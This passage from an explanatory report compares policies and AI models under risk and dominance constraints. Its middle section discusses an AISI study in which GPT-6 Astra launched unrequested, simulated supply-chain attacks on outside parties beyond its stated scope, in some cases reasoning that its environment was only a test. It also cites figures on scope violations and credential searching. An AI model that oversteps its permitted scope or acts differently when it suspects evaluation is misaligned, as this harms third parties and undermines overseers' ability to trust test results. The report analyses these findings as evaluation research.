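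The limit makes the method choose small, reliable gains over large, uncertain ones. Suppose a treatment has an estimated effect of 10 with a standard deviation of 10 in one group, and an estimated effect of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in another group of the same size. The probability of harm is about 16% in the first group and 0.1% in the second. Treating everyone gives an average gain of 5.5, but the average probability of harm is about 8%. With a limit of 5%, the method treats only the second group, and the average gain falls to 0.5.

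In simulations, the constraint reduced the share of groups that the new policy harmed. With small or noisy samples, a limit of around 5% even improved average outcomes, because it kept the method from acting on effects that were probably noise.

The war data also don't show what a different score would have done, because the old tables always gave the same score to regions with the same inputs. The likelihood-ratio cap and safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) would therefore both have allowed no change. Jia and colleagues instead extrapolate by assuming that similar regions respond similarly. In their simulations, stronger versions of this assumption led to more extrapolation and more groups harmed.

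With a limit of 10%, the new tables generally rated regions as more secure than the old tables did. They also put more weight on economic and social conditions and less on military ones. This fits Dell and Querubin's finding, since higher security scores would probably have meant fewer air strikes. But nobody used the new tables, so the improvement is only a model's estimate. The model also assumes that a decision about one region doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful if insurgents can move between them.

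The 10% limit is also fairly loose, since it allows up to 195 of the 1,954 regions, on average, to end up worse off than under the old tables. The baseline was poor, so doing no worse than it is a weak standard.

Average conditional risk can detect harm to particular groups even when dominance holds. But it would be zero if the learned policy in the running example had a lower mean cost in every group of users while doubling the catastrophe rate in each. The measure also ignores the size of the harm, so a group whose outcomes become slightly worse counts as much as one whose outcomes become much worse.

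### A new AI model and its predecessor

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) compared a new OpenAI model with two of its predecessors in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. The researchers work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and lists the findings as published on 28 September 2026. They gave the models security exercises with a stated scope and recorded how often the models went on to attack outside parties without being asked. The exercises and attacks were all simulated, and OpenAI's safeguards against such behaviour were switched off.

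*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios.

The difference between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios. The researchers set aside the ten that most often produced the behaviour in Astra for closer study, and used the other 90 to measure how common the behaviour was. They ran each scenario five times. Repeated runs of one scenario tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of runs on different scenarios. But even if the five runs of each scenario always had the same result, leaving only 90 independent results per model, the difference would be about four standard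 errors.

The rates don't estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because the instructions for writing the scenarios described situations likely to produce the behaviour. Small changes to a scenario could also change the result greatly. On the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra completed an attack in 4 of 49. Adding that sentence made a larger difference than replacing Sol with Astra did in the main test.

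OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In one test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks without the usual safeguards, Sol exceeded its permitted scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol (34 versus 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

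Both sets of results could be right, because they come from different scenarios. Suppose real use is a mix of scenarios like AISI's and tasks like OpenAI's internal ones, and that a flag and an attack are equally bad. Astra would then misbehave more often than Sol overall only if scenarios like AISI's made up more than about 0.3% of use. If an attack is worse than a typical flag, Astra would become the more harmful model at an even smaller share. None of these tests measures how much real use resembles AISI's scenarios, so they don't show which model would cause more harm in deployment.

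A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Astra seemed to comment more often than its predecessors that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase but can't tell how much. If Astra recognises the simulation more often than Sol, comparing the two doesn't cancel the resulting error. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a later study of an incident at AISI, left Astra out of its main analysis for this reason. But three other models in that study attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that the person affected was real.

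It isn't clear that Sol deserves trust as a baseline, since it exceeded its scope in nearly half the cases in OpenAI's own test. The drift in risk from one model to the next, described earlier, is also a concern. Astra's rate in AISI's test is about 4.6 times Sol's, so a rule that allowed each new model up to five times its predecessor's rate would have approved Astra, even though GPT-5.5 had shown no attacks.

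An older model may also look safe because it lacks the skill to do much damage. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI exercise on a well-defended simulated company network, Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Years of safe service from Sol would therefore be weak evidence of what Astra might do with abilities that Sol never had. Sol's rate of harms that need those abilities is close to zero, so a strict dominance constraint would require Astra's rate to be close to zero as well, which no practical number of test runs could confirm.

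This makes the choice of scenarios even more important. Souly and colleagues based theirs on recent incidents, which makes them realistic but limits them to known kinds of failure. According to Help Net Security, AISI acknowledges that a full assessment would also have to find failures that no earlier model has shown. OpenAI likewise cautions, in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

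### Which of these comparisons tested dominance?

None of the three was designed to test dominance, but Waymo compared crash rates at more than one level of severity. Every crash with a serious injury is also a crash with an injury, so the two rates are points on the same curve of exceedance probabilities, and Waymo's cars have clearly lower rates than human drivers at both. This supports first-order dominance up to serious injury, but leaves open whether it holds for deaths and for crashes with many victims.

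Jia and colleagues compared means, one for each group, and didn't look at the distribution of outcomes within a group.

AISI and OpenAI compared rates of misbehaviour. In AISI's scenarios, Astra was more likely than Sol to reach the most severe outcome measured, which is enough to reject dominance there. OpenAI's results favour Astra, but they can't establish dominance even on OpenAI's own tasks, because a model with fewer serious flags in total can still have a higher rate of the worst ones.
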